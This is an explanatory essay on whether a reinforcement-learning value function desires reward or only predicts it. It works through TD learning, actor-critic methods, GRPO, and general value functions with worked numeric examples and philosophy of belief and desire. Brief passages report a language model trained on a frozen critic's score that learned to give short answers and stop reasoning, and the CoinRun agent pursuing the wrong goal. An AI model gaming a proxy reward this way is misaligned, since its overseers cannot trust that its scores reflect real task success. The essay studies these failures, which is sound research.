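# Whether a Learned Value Function Values Reward or Only Predicts It

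## What a value function is, and what would make it a belief or a desire

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a number, called the reward, that it receives after each step. A chess program might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 after every other move. A robot learning to walk might receive a reward in proportion to its forward motion. Since most steps in many tasks earn nothing, many of these systems also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will eventually follow from the present situation.

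Researchers describe value functions in two ways that seem to be in tension. In the opening chapter of the field's standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto (2018) call values predictions of rewards, and therefore secondary to rewards. A few lines later, they write that agents choose actions based on these values and seek the states where value is highest. The first description makes a value sound like a belief, while the second makes it sound more like a desire.

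The difference between valuing reward and predicting it hardly matters for building a working program, but it does matter for determining what a trained system wants. A meteorologist can forecast rain without wanting any, and a system could likewise contain an accurate forecast of its own reward without any part of it pursuing reward.

### Reward, return and value

In the textbook picture, an agent picks actions, and everything else is its environment. At each step the agent is in some state, acts, receives a reward, and moves to a new state. "Agent" is a technical word here, and a program of a few lines qualifies. Some philosophers still think the word is apt. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, a 2024 paper by Patrick Butlin, argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, and that those which search ahead using a model of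 their environment have a richer form.

The return is the sum of the rewards still to come. Usually later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 contributes 1 to the return if it comes on the next step, 0.9 if it comes one step later, and 0.81 if it comes one step after that.

A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which maps states to actions or to probabilities of actions. Some systems keep the policy in a separate component, called the actor. The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. Both definitions must include the policy, because a corridor with food at the end has little value for an agent that always turns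 back halfway.

Reward and value often differ. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide to the subject for philosophers of mind, the philosopher Julia Haas gives the example of making coffee. Grinding the beans is almost certainly not rewarding, but it has a high expected value because it leads, a few steps later, to the reward of drinking the coffee.

An agent rarely knows the true values and has to estimate them from experience. It could wait until an episode (one run through the task) is over, add up the rewards and correct its estimates then. Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, makes the correction sooner. Haas illustrates it with a weather forecast, an example that goes back to Sutton. On Monday a forecaster gives Saturday a 90% chance of rain, and on Tuesday only 60%. There is no need to wait for Saturday to see that Monday's figure was probably too high; the forecaster can lower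 it on Tuesday, using the later forecast as the standard. The rule for a value function has the same shape. After a step from state S to state S′ with reward R, the agent computes the TD error,

δ = R + γV(S′) − V(S),

and moves the old estimate part of the way toward the new one:

V(S) ← V(S) + αδ.

The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far each update moves the estimate. The error is positive when things turn out better than estimated and negative when they turn out worse. Each estimate is checked against another estimate, and only the rewards received along the way tie them to the facts.

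### A corridor with a pizza at the end

For example, suppose an agent walks down a corridor from position A to position B, and then from B to a pizza, where it receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. The step from A to B earns no reward. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and the value estimates for A and B both start at 0. The end state has a value of 0 by definition, since no reward follows it.

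On the first walk, the step from A to B brings no reward and V(B) is still 0, so the TD error is 0 and V(A) stays at 0. The step from B to the pizza brings a reward of 1 against an estimate of 0, so the error is 1 and V(B) rises by half of that, to 0.5. On the second walk, discounting reduces B's estimate of 0.5 to 0.45, so the error at A is 0.45 and V(A) rises to 0.225. At B the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and V(B) rises to 0.75.

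| After episode | V(A) | V(B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| 10 | 0.890 | 0.999 |
| In the limit | 0.9 | 1 |

The estimates settle at 1 for B and 0.9 for A, which are the true discounted returns. Value has spread backward from the pizza, one position per walk, so A now has a high estimate even though it never yields any reward.

This arithmetic doesn't require the agent to want the reward. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, the sixth chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, introduces the same rule through a commuter who keeps re-estimating how long the drive home will take. The driver leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip. Rain raises the estimate to 40, a clear highway cuts it to 35, a slow truck puts it back to 40, and the drive takes 43. The "reward" on each leg is the number of minutes it takes, so a driver who tried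 to maximize reward would try to make the trip longer. The update rule works equally well if the minutes are negative. Sutton and Barto note that they would make them negative if the aim were to shorten the trip, but that they don't need to because the example concerns only prediction.

### One table, three uses

Suppose the corridor agent has finished learning, and its table lists 0.9 for A and 1 for B. If an engineer displays these numbers to see how training went, but the agent's policy doesn't use them to walk the corridor, the table serves as an instrument reading.

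An engineer might instead use the table to train a separate actor, in which case researchers call the table a critic. After each action the system computes the TD error. If the error is positive, the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action in that state, and if it is negative, less likely. With the finished table, a step from A to B produces an error of 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, so the actor doesn't change. Standing still at A produces 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09, so the actor becomes less likely to stand still there. The critic changes the actor more early in training. On the second walk, the step from A to B produced an error of +0.45 although no reward had arrived, and an actor in training would have become more likely to take that step only because of the critic's estimate for B. Once the actor has learned, the engineer can delete the critic and the agent will still walk to the pizza.

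Finally, the agent can pick its moves directly from the table. At A, going forward is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and staying put is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the agent goes forward. It needs to know where each move leads to do this with V, but not with Q, because a Q table has an entry for each move, here 0.9 for going forward and 0.81 for staying. This arrangement has no separate actor, and the policy is the rule "take the move with the highest number".

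The numbers are identical in all three cases, so inspecting the table would not show which case it belongs to, but changing an entry would. Suppose someone overwrites the entry for B with 0. The engineer's screen now shows a wrong figure, and the agent keeps walking. If the table is a critic, the wrong entry has no effect on an actor that has stopped learning. If the actor is still training, the critic penalizes the step from A to B with an error of −0.9, at least until further walks to the pizza correct the entry. The agent that picks its moves from the table stops at once, because going forward now scores 0 and staying put scores 0.81, and it may never start again. If it keeps learning, each idle step shrinks its estimate for A by 5%, but the estimate never reaches 0, so an agent that always takes the highest-scoring move will not return to B and correct the entry.

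### Belief, desire and direction of fit

Philosophers' standard picture of the difference between believing and wanting comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's 1957 book *Intention*. She imagined a man going round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists could match word for word, but they differ in what counts as the mistake when a list and the basket disagree. If a list includes eggs and there are none in the basket, the shopper's mistake is in what he bought, and he should go back for eggs, while the detective's mistake is in the list, and the detective should cross them out.

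Anscombe's subject was the knowledge people have of their intentional actions. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the shopper's list to stand for practical thought and the detective's for "speculative" thought, which only records. Later philosophers applied the contrast to desire and belief and called it "direction of fit". Beliefs are meant to match the world, and a belief that doesn't is mistaken. Desires are meant to make the world match them, and having an unsatisfied desire is not an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) likens a belief to a statement ("the door is shut"), which the world makes true or false, and a desire to a command ("shut the door"), which someone fulfills by changing the world.

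This is still a metaphor, since "meant" doesn't describe anything measurable about a belief or a number in a table. In 1994, Michael Smith tried to replace it with a description of how beliefs and desires behave. Let p be any claim, such as that there is milk in the fridge. On his account, a belief that p tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content that not p. A desire that p tends to survive that perception and dispose the person to bring p about. Someone who opens the fridge and sees no milk stops believing there is milk but still wants it, and may go out and buy some.

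Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, argue that this does not work as a definition. Some beliefs survive contrary appearances. Their character Fred sees enormous black clouds coming and agrees that it looks like rain, but remains sure that it will stay dry. It would be odd to conclude that he merely hopes so. Some desires also give way to the facts, as when a football fan stops supporting a team whenever it starts losing. Smith's definition of belief is also circular, because a perception replaces an old belief only if the person accepts the perception as accurate, which is itself a belief. For example, an experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot, dry road still believes the road is dry, because she knows the puddle is an illusion.

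The distinction could instead rest on a rule that beliefs ought to change to fit the world and the world ought to change to fit desires. Sobel and Copp argue that this is circular too, because the rule relies on the difference between a state being true and merely being satisfied, which it was supposed to explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is little sign of a consensus on what direction of fit literally amounts to. Philosophers also disagree about whether a tendency to act, a tendency to feel pleasure or something else is essential to desire.

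These objections weaken the definition more than the two patterns of behavior that Smith described, and we can look for those patterns in a value function. The learning rule makes the table resemble the detective's list. If someone removes the pizza, the next walk ends with no reward where the estimate was 1, the TD error at B is −1, and the estimate drops to 0.5. The rule corrects the mismatch by changing the estimate, not the corridor. But when the agent uses the table to pick its moves, it follows the same estimate down the corridor toward the pizza, as the shopper follows his list to the eggs. In Smith's account, giving way to contrary evidence is characteristic of a belief, and moving someone to act is characteristic of a desire. The corridor table does both, so it has no single direction of fit.

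### Three tests

It helps to ask narrower questions, each of which an experiment could answer without a finished theory of belief and desire.

The action test is whether changing the estimate changes what the agent does. In a car, for example, a passenger's phone and the built-in navigation unit may both display an expected arrival time. Changing the time on the phone doesn't affect the trip, but changing the figures the navigation unit uses to compare routes sends the car down a different road. Overwriting the entry for B applied this test to the corridor table, and the result depended on how the agent used the table. Timing matters when testing a critic, because changing the critic alters the agent's later behavior through training but not its present behavior.

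A positive result on the action test is not enough to show that the estimate is a desire, because beliefs guide action too. If the shopper comes to believe that the shop is closed, he will stay at home, but his belief about opening hours is not a desire. The test separates estimates that affect what the agent does from those that only an observer reads.

The correction test is whether the estimate changes when the agent learns a relevant fact without receiving any new reward. Suppose a woman is about to walk to her favorite café when a friend calls to say that it closed down this morning. She stops expecting a good breakfast there during the call, without having to make several wasted trips first. In the corridor example, if the agent sees through a window that somebody has taken the pizza, the table's entries for A and B stay at 0.9 and 1, because nothing in the TD rule links that sight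 to them. Even after the first walk to the empty end of the corridor, V(A) is still 0.9, because the agent updates it on the way, before it finds the pizza missing. Only V(B) falls, to 0.5. On the second empty walk, V(A) drops to 0.675 and V(B) to 0.25.

Researchers call such a stored number a cached value because the agent looks it up instead of recomputing it from what it knows about outcomes. An agent with a model of the corridor that includes where the pizza is and what it yields could recompute both values as soon as it looked through the window, and get 0. Its estimates respond to information as a sensible forecast would. Again, this alone does not show whether they are beliefs or desires. Fred's belief about the rain resists information and is still a belief. The woman genuinely wished to walk to the café, but the phone call ended that wish because she only wanted to go there for the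 breakfast.

The object test concerns what the agent wants, if it wants anything. Reward and the outcome that normally produces it arrive together during training, so the test makes the agent choose between reward without the outcome and the outcome without reward. The test follows the AI safety researcher Alex Turner's definition of a "reward optimizer", an agent that collects a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward with the task undone to the task done without reward. In Turner's example, the agent chooses between getting the reward without eating the pizza and eating the pizza without getting the reward. The definition refers only to choices, so an agent could satisfy it without explicitly representing reward. Turner doubts that trained agents will generally be reward optimizers.

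The object test does not distinguish a student who cares about grades for their own sake from one who needs a grade to get a job, because both would take the grade.

The three tests can give different results for the same system. The agent that picks its moves from the finished corridor table tests positive on the action test, because changing an entry changes its next step, but negative on the correction test, because seeing that the pizza is missing doesn't change its numbers. An agent that plans with a model can test positive on both. The object test remains unresolved for either agent, because reward and pizza always came together in this corridor. An estimate of 0.9 at A fits both an agent heading for food and one heading for the number 1. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to build a second door with the reward behind it but no pizza.

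## The view that the value function is only a forecast

The view that a value function is only a forecast is strongest for a critic, which helps train a separate actor and has no part in choosing the finished agent's moves. A proponent can state what the critic forecasts and what would make the forecast wrong. They can also delete the critic after training and show that the agent behaves exactly as before.

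### What makes a value estimate wrong

A forecast has to be capable of being wrong. For a value function, the standard is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = E[R + γV(S′)]

E stands for the average over what might happen next when the agent follows its policy from state s. The value of a state must equal the expected reward on the next step plus the discounted expected value of the next state. In the finished corridor table, B satisfies the equation because 1 = 1 + 0.9 × 0, and A satisfies it because 0.9 = 0 + 0.9 × 1. The table from the second walk, with 0.225 for A and 0.75 for B, doesn't satisfy it at A, where the value should be 0.675. If the discount factor is below 1 and rewards are bounded, exactly one set of values satisfies the equation at every state, and every other table is mistaken. The TD error measures the gap between the two sides from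 a single step of experience.

The correct value of a state depends partly on how the agent behaves. Suppose the agent stays at A half the time and otherwise walks on to B and the pizza. The correct value of A is then about 0.82, not 0.9, because the delays discount the reward further. A listed value of 0.9 is too high for this agent, though it would be correct for one that never stayed at A.

The reward can't be wrong in this way. An engineer who changes the reward for the pizza to 2 has set a different task and made no error, but a value table that still lists 1 for B is now wrong.

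Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, made this point in an exchange with Steven Byrnes, who studies how a brain-like AI might go wrong. Byrnes had written that an AI's value function might differ from its reward function, as though that were a fault. Demski answered that the two are supposed to differ, and gave the example of an agent that is rewarded for being high up. Near the top of a slide, its reward is high but its value is low, because it will soon be at the bottom. Suppose the agent's reward after every step is its height in meters, and the discount factor is 0.9. If it stays forever on a platform 1 meter up, its value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it is at the top of a 3-meter slide and its next step takes it to the ground, where it stays, its value is 0.

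Byrnes replied that he had been thinking of an agent that plans by scoring whole imagined futures, and so chooses by its value estimates. Demski pointed out that even such an agent needs one total for each future, including rewards that come after the imagined stretch ends, while a reward function gives a separate number for each moment. Byrnes agreed that the value estimates should be compared with the expected sum of rewards. Demski later proposed that the estimates should never be catastrophically wrong, however good they are on average, which is a stricter standard but still one for predictions.

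Trained critics behave like forecasts in at least one surprising way. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) studied an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The game gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe, and adds or subtracts 0.1 when the agent's health rises or falls. The researchers swapped the agent's inventories between an early and a late moment in each of 10,000 episodes, leaving the rest of each scene unchanged. In 89.1% of the pairs, the late inventory lowered the critic's estimate in both scenes.

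The agent has already received the reward for the extra tools and can't receive it again, so a forecast of future reward should fall as the inventory fills up, even though a human player would be glad to have the tools. The agent has no memory, and the inventory is its best indication of how much of the available reward it has already collected.

Still, the fact that an estimate can be correct or incorrect doesn't show that it is *only* a forecast. The Bellman equation also applies to a table of values that an agent uses to pick its moves. To defend the claim that the value function is only a forecast, we have to look at what a critic does.

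### One actor-critic update

Suppose that at A, the corridor agent's actor goes forward or stays put, each with 50% probability. The critic has the table from the end of the first walk, with 0 for A and 0.5 for B.

The actor receives an observation, which here is just that the agent is at A. It picks "forward", and the environment moves the agent to B and returns a reward of 0. The TD error is 0.45, as it was on the second walk. The learning program uses it to correct the critic's estimate for A, and also to change the actor's parameters, θ (theta):

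θ ← θ + βδ∇ln π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability the actor gave to the action it took, and β (beta) is a step size. The gradient ∇ln π(a|s) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that action more likely.

Suppose this actor has a single parameter, θ, and goes forward with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 the probability is 50% and the gradient for "forward" is 0.5. With a step size of 1, θ rises to 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225, and the probability rises to 55.6%.

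The actor never receives the reward or the value estimate as an input. Both numbers affect it only by setting the size and direction of changes to its parameters. After training stops, the actor continues to map observations to actions without either number.

### Why a wrong baseline cancels out

In its simplest role, the critic supplies a baseline, which the program subtracts from the return before updating the actor. A baseline can be badly wrong without changing the actor's average update.

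Take a task with one state and two actions. Going left earns 1, going right earns 0, and the episode ends after either. The actor picks each half the time, and θ now controls the probability of going left. The gradient is +0.5 when the actor goes left and −0.5 when it goes right. If the program subtracts a constant b from the return, the change in θ (again with a step size of 1) is 0.5 × (1 − b) after going left and −0.5 × (0 − b) = 0.5b after going right. Since each happens half the time, the average change is

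½ × 0.5(1 − b) + ½ × 0.5b = 0.25,

and b has dropped out.

| Baseline b | Change after going left | Change after going right | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | −4.5 | 5 | 0.25 |

This works for any number of actions. Their probabilities always sum to 1, so making one more likely lowers the combined probability of the others, and the effect of a term that is the same for every action averages to zero. The baseline can also differ from state to state, as a critic's estimates do, provided it doesn't depend on which action the actor takes.

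The baseline does affect noise. The state is worth 0.5 to this actor, and with a baseline of 0.5 every try gives exactly the right change. With a baseline of 10, each try shifts the actor by more than 4 in one direction or the other, and it takes many tries for these shifts to average out to the right change. A better critic therefore makes learning faster, but the critic's estimates don't change which action the training favors on average, even if they are far too high.

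### Agents that have no critic

If the critic only reduces noise, engineers should be able to replace it with another way of reducing noise, and to discard it after training. They commonly do both when training language models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unlocking the Critic* that even engineers who train a critic discard it when training ends.

Many engineers no longer train a value function. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, has the model write several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. If two of four answers are correct and earn 1 each, while the other two earn 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct answers +1 and the wrong ones −1. If all four answers earn the same reward, none of them changes the model. *A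 First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) places GRPO in a larger family of methods that replace the value network with a baseline from sampled responses. Every word of an answer gets the same score under GRPO, so a good step in a failed answer is scored the same as the mistake that ruined it.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source developers have largely abandoned critics since DeepSeek's R1 model showed strong reasoning after training with GRPO. The paper compares GRPO with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method, in more than 1,200 training runs on simulated control tasks, math problems and computer-terminal tasks. PPO generally did better when each update used a small batch of attempts. GRPO often caught up with larger batches, which average out noise without a critic. On math problems,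 GRPO matched a version of PPO that relied lightly on its critic. On the hardest control task, a simulated running robot with 200 steps per episode, the same version of PPO was still ahead at the largest batch size, 65,536.

These results are awkward for anyone who thinks that a trained agent's desires are in its critic. A model trained with PPO would lose its desires on the day of its release, and a model trained with GRPO would never have had any, although the two can reach about the same accuracy on the same problems. (Whether a language model forms value estimates of its own, inside the network that writes the answers, is a separate question.)

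### When the critic's errors reach the actor

The cancellation applies only to the estimate for the state the agent is leaving, which is the same whatever the agent does next. Most actor-critic methods use the TD error, which also includes the estimate for the state the agent enters. That estimate depends on the action, so it doesn't cancel.

Suppose the corridor has a side door at A that leads to an empty room, C, where the episode ends with no reward. The critic has the right values for A and B, but by mistake it lists 2 for C. When the agent goes through the side door, the TD error is

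δ = 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 0.9 = +0.9,

and the program makes the actor more likely to do it again. Going forward to B produces an error of 0. The actor is learning to enter an empty room, and the only thing drawing it there is a number in the critic's table. If the critic had overrated A by the same amount, both actions would have had the same amount subtracted, and the mistake would have canceled out.

The main objection to the forecast view is that the value function stands in for reward during training. Reward is supposed to reinforce behavior, but the value function's estimate of reward does so instead, and its errors affect behavior as much as its correct predictions do.

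The mistake may not last if the critic keeps learning. At a learning rate of 0.5, the first visit to the empty room lowers its estimate for C to 1 and raises the one for A to 1.35. On the second visit, the TD error for going through the side door is already 0.9 − 1.35 = −0.45, so the program makes that choice less likely. The Bellman equation still distinguishes right estimates from wrong ones, and experience moves the critic toward the right ones. But if the critic is not updated, the actor gets a TD error of +0.9 every time it enters the empty room.

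The engineer decides how strong this influence is. In PPO, they do so by setting λ (lambda), a parameter between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the program compares the rewards that actually followed with the critic's estimate for the current state, so the critic is only a baseline. At lower settings, the program relies more on the critic's estimates for later states. Wei and colleagues tested three levels of reliance. At the first step of a long run, the actual outcome had a weight of about 0.51 at the lightest level, 0.14 at the middle one, and 0.000045 at the heaviest, where estimates that include the critic's later predictions had nearly all the remaining weight.

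Their results fit the objection, since larger batches did not remove the harm from relying heavily on an imperfect critic. Larger batches reduce noise, but they can't correct an update that points in the wrong direction on average, and the researchers expected heavy reliance on the critic to produce such updates. On math problems, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic once batches reached about 1,000 attempts, although it only tied with the other two PPO versions.

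Li and colleagues went further and made a critic the only source of reward. They first trained a language model on math problems with PPO, using a program that checked the answers. At every point in an answer, the critic was trained to predict whether the final result would be correct, so its estimate was a forecast of success. Given one correct and one incorrect answer from late in the model's training, the critic scored the correct one higher about 96% of the time. The figure was about 84% when both answers were to the same problem, a harder comparison because recognizing easy problems doesn't help.

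The researchers then froze the critic and trained the model to get high scores from it. Among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, the critic tended to score longer ones lower, with a correlation of −0.43 between length and score. When the raw score was the reward, the model stopped reasoning, since short answers scored better whether or not they were right.

The successful method corrected the score for length and then turned it into a yes or no, so that raising the score further above the threshold made no difference. A model trained this way matched ordinary PPO without any checked answers during that stage. With a score that was corrected for length but left continuous, the model first did better than one trained on checked answers and then lost the gain.

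Ordinary PPO doesn't go this far, because real rewards keep entering the updates and the critic keeps learning. But the experiment shows that errors with little effect on a critic's forecasts can still harm an actor trained on them. The critic's bias ruined a model trained to maximize its scores, even though the critic could still pick out correct answers most of the time.

### Shaping an actor and being consulted by it

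A defender of the forecast view can accept all of this and reply that the actor doesn't consult the value function when it acts, even though the value function shaped it during training. Suppose a teacher marks homework with an answer key that contains a mistake. The students learn the mistake and may repeat it for years, but they don't have the key during the exam. We need to know what the key taught them to explain what they write, but correcting the key during the exam wouldn't change their answers.

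The reply is correct about finished agents with separate actors. It also fits the fact that the actor and critic often have to learn different things. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The agent needs to know whether the current part is defective to choose well, but it needs to know how many parts are left to predict the return of an agent that always chooses well. An ideal critic could therefore discard the information about the current part, and an actor that saw only what this critic kept could do no better than reject everything.

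The same researchers trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate new levels automatically. They compared agents whose actor and critic share most of one network, as in many agents, with agents whose actor and critic have separate networks. The separate critic network held 35% more information about which level the agent was in than the shared network did, while the separate actor network held 20% less. The separate critic network held 48% less information than the shared network about which action the agent had just taken, while the separate actor network held 23% more.

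The critic still influenced the actor when the two had separate networks, because the actor's updates used the critic's estimates. When the researchers gave the critic an additional learning task, the situations the actor visited changed, and in most cases they came to contain more of the information that the task required. For PPO, however, the researchers found no significant change in how well the actor extracted information about value from its observations, so there was no sign that it had learned what the critic had learned.

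So the reply refutes the claim that a fully trained actor pursues whatever its critic rates highly, but it does not refute the objection's point about training.

### The CoinRun experiment

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which an actor's behavior did not match its critic's value estimates. The researchers used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, a Procgen game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 for touching the coin, which ends the episode. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers later put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

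To find out what the critic had learned, the researchers compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

The researchers describe this as the critic valuing the wrong thing, but it's also what we should expect from a forecast. In every training level, the coin was beside the end wall, so seeing the wall was enough to predict that 10 points were close, and seeing the coin added nothing to the prediction. The critic was right throughout training and became wrong when the researchers moved the coin, because the wall no longer meant that the points were close.

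They then let the character walk through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been during training. The agent kept going in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, whereas an actor that pursued the critic's highest estimate would have stopped at the peak or turned back after passing through the wall. The researchers concluded that the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to predict reward at the wall.

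The disagreement is more striking because this actor and critic shared the convolutional network that processes the image, and only their final stages differed. They generalized differently even though both used the same visual features.

The experiment is limited evidence about value functions in general. The agent was a small network with no memory, and touching the coin had always ended the episode, so neither the actor nor the critic had any experience of what lies beyond the wall. PPO's design already guarantees that the actor doesn't use the critic's output when it acts, but it leaves open whether training will bring the actor's behavior into line with the critic's estimates. The experiment showed that training had not done so in this new situation. The evidence that the critic ignored the coin is also incomplete. When the researchers mapped which parts of the image most affected the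 critic's estimate, the end wall stood out, but the coin sometimes did too, and they acknowledged that it might matter somewhat.

Other researchers have reproduced the actor's behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, reports the same run to the end of the level, and also reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learns to find them anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels again followed the wrong goal when tested on 50,000 others, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) demonstrates the general problem in simple grid worlds. These findings are about where agents go, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the critic measurements or the test with the permeable wall. The evidence that the actor and critic disagree therefore still comes from the original experiment.

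Unlike the CoinRun critic, the critic in the Crafter study responded to the object that earned the reward. In Crafter, an agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues took 3,483 moments just before the agent collected its first diamond and edited the scene, removing the diamond, the pickaxe or both. In 95.61% of cases, the critic's estimate was highest when both were present. Diamonds and pickaxes don't always appear together in Crafter, so a critic that ignored either would make worse predictions during training. In the CoinRun training levels, a critic could ignore the coin without making worse predictions, so its failure to respond to the coin is probably due more to those levels than to a general limitation of critics.

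In Crafter, too, an actor and a critic can agree without the actor consulting the critic. The agent ended 69.0% of episodes by walking into lava, and in about 72% of those cases the critic's estimate just beforehand was negative. Naderi and colleagues call these "depressed states" and write of suicide, but the behavior may have a plainer explanation in the rewards. The agent loses 0.1 reward for each point of health it loses but nothing for dying in lava, and in almost every case it was about to run out of food, water or energy. If the critic's estimate is −0.2, stepping into the lava produces a TD error of 0 + 0 − (−0.2) = +0.2, so training makes the step more likely. Once the actor has learned to take that step, the agent would walk into the lava even if the critic were deleted. Another agent, trained with a penalty of 2 for dying, didn't walk into the lava and collected more diamonds.

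## General value functions: predictions that are learned but not pursued

Richard Sutton's group at the University of Alberta trained thousands of value functions on a robot to predict signals that nobody supposes the robot wants, such as light, motor current and the time left before a collision. These value functions use the same learning rule as a critic that predicts reward, but they are a cleaner case of prediction. Training also pushes a critic's agent toward reward, so someone could suspect that the critic values reward as well as predicting it.

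### Four choices that define a forecast

An ordinary value function forecasts reward. A general value function, or GVF, can forecast any signal, under any policy. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, define one by four choices. The target policy is the way of behaving that the forecast is about, which need not be how the robot is behaving now. The signal is the number that the forecast adds up, step by step. The termination function gives, for each state, the probability that the sum continues after the agent arrives there. The terminal signal is one last number that joins the sum when it stops. In symbols,

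q(s, a; π, γ, r, z) = E[r(S₁) + r(S₂) + … + r(S_T) + z(S_T)]

Here the agent starts in state s, takes action a and then follows the target policy π. The signal is r, the terminal signal is z, and T is the step at which the termination function γ stops the sum. A constant γ of 0.9 means a 10% chance of stopping at every step. The first step's signal always counts, the second's counts 90% of the time and the third's 81% of the time, so on average this is the same as discounting by 0.9 per step.

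The sum can stop while the world carries on. Sutton and colleagues give the example of a racer's spouse, who may not care when the race ends but does care when the racer comes home for dinner. Their other examples include a board game and two safety questions for a robot:

| Forecast | Target policy | Signal | The sum stops | Terminal signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a game | The player's own | 0 | When the game ends | +1 for a win, −1 for a loss |
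| Moves left in the game | The player's own | 1 per move | When the game ends | 0 |
| Time until the robot reaches an obstacle | Always drive forward | 1 per step | When the front proximity sensor passes a threshold | 0 |
| Time until a wheel stops turning | Always choose "stop" | 1 per step | When the wheel's speed falls below a threshold | 0 |

A forecast of a game's result is an ordinary value function because it predicts the game's rewards. A forecast of how many moves are left concerns the same game and player, but a high number is neither good nor bad for the player.

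### The same learning rule

The TD error for a GVF is

δ = r(S′) + (1 − γ(S′))z(S′) + γ(S′)q(S′, π) − q(S, A),

where q(S′, π) is the estimate for the next state, averaged over the actions the target policy might take there. If the signal is reward, the terminal signal is 0 and γ is constant, this is the same TD error as in the corridor.

Suppose the corridor agent is a robot whose motors draw 0.3 amps on the way from A to B and 0.5 amps on the way from B to the pizza. With the same discount factor of 0.9 and learning rate of 0.5, the first walk raises the forecasts of motor current from 0 to 0.15 for A and 0.25 for B. On the second walk, the error at A is 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.375, so the forecast for A rises to about 0.34. The forecasts settle at 0.75 for A and 0.5 for B. The same program that learned the pizza table could learn these forecasts, with amps in place of reward.

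Learning a forecast is harder when the robot behaves differently from the target policy. A robot that wanders about rarely drives straight forward for long, so it must use short snippets of experience to learn what driving forward would lead to. Sutton and colleagues kept this kind of learning stable by using a TD method with a second set of weights. The ordinary TD method is enough when a forecast is about the robot's actual behavior.

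A GVF also has the same standard of correctness as a value function for reward. Its estimates are accurate to the extent that they match the average sums that would follow, and Sutton and colleagues propose extending this idea of truth to all knowledge of the world. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019) objects that it is unclear how far such predictions count as knowledge. But the comparison with reward requires only that a forecast can be right or wrong, which is possible even if it doesn't meet a philosopher's standard for knowledge.

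### Thousands of predictions on one robot

The robot was the Critterbot, a comma-shaped machine on three wheels with sensors for light, heat, sound, magnetic fields, nearby obstacles and the state of its motors. The Horde architecture runs many small learners, called demons, on the same stream of experience. Each demon has its own GVF.

One demon learned to predict how long the robot would take to reach a wall. Another learned to predict how long a spinning wheel would take to stop, first on carpet, then with the robot suspended in the air, then on a wood floor. Each change made the old prediction wrong, and further experience corrected it. A belief about stopping times should behave this way, and the corridor table behaves very similarly when someone removes the pizza.

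*Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot* (Modayil, White and Sutton, 2011) describes a robot, the Critterbot, that learned 2,160 predictions at once. "Nexting" is a psychologists' term for the constant small predictions people make about what they will sense next, such as the next note of a melody. The Critterbot's predictions covered its 53 sensor readings and 487 of the internal features that its program computed from the sensors, each over four timescales from about 0.1 to 8 seconds. The researchers treated each signal as if it were a reward and applied a standard TD method. A laptop updated all the predictions ten times per second, taking 55 milliseconds each time.

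The robot did most of its learning within 30 minutes. It circled a square pen about two meters wide, passing a lamp roughly every 40 seconds, and its forecasts of a light sensor's reading rose and fell before the reading did. In an extension of the method, it learned to forecast how much power its motors would use until the light sensor reached its maximum or about two seconds passed.

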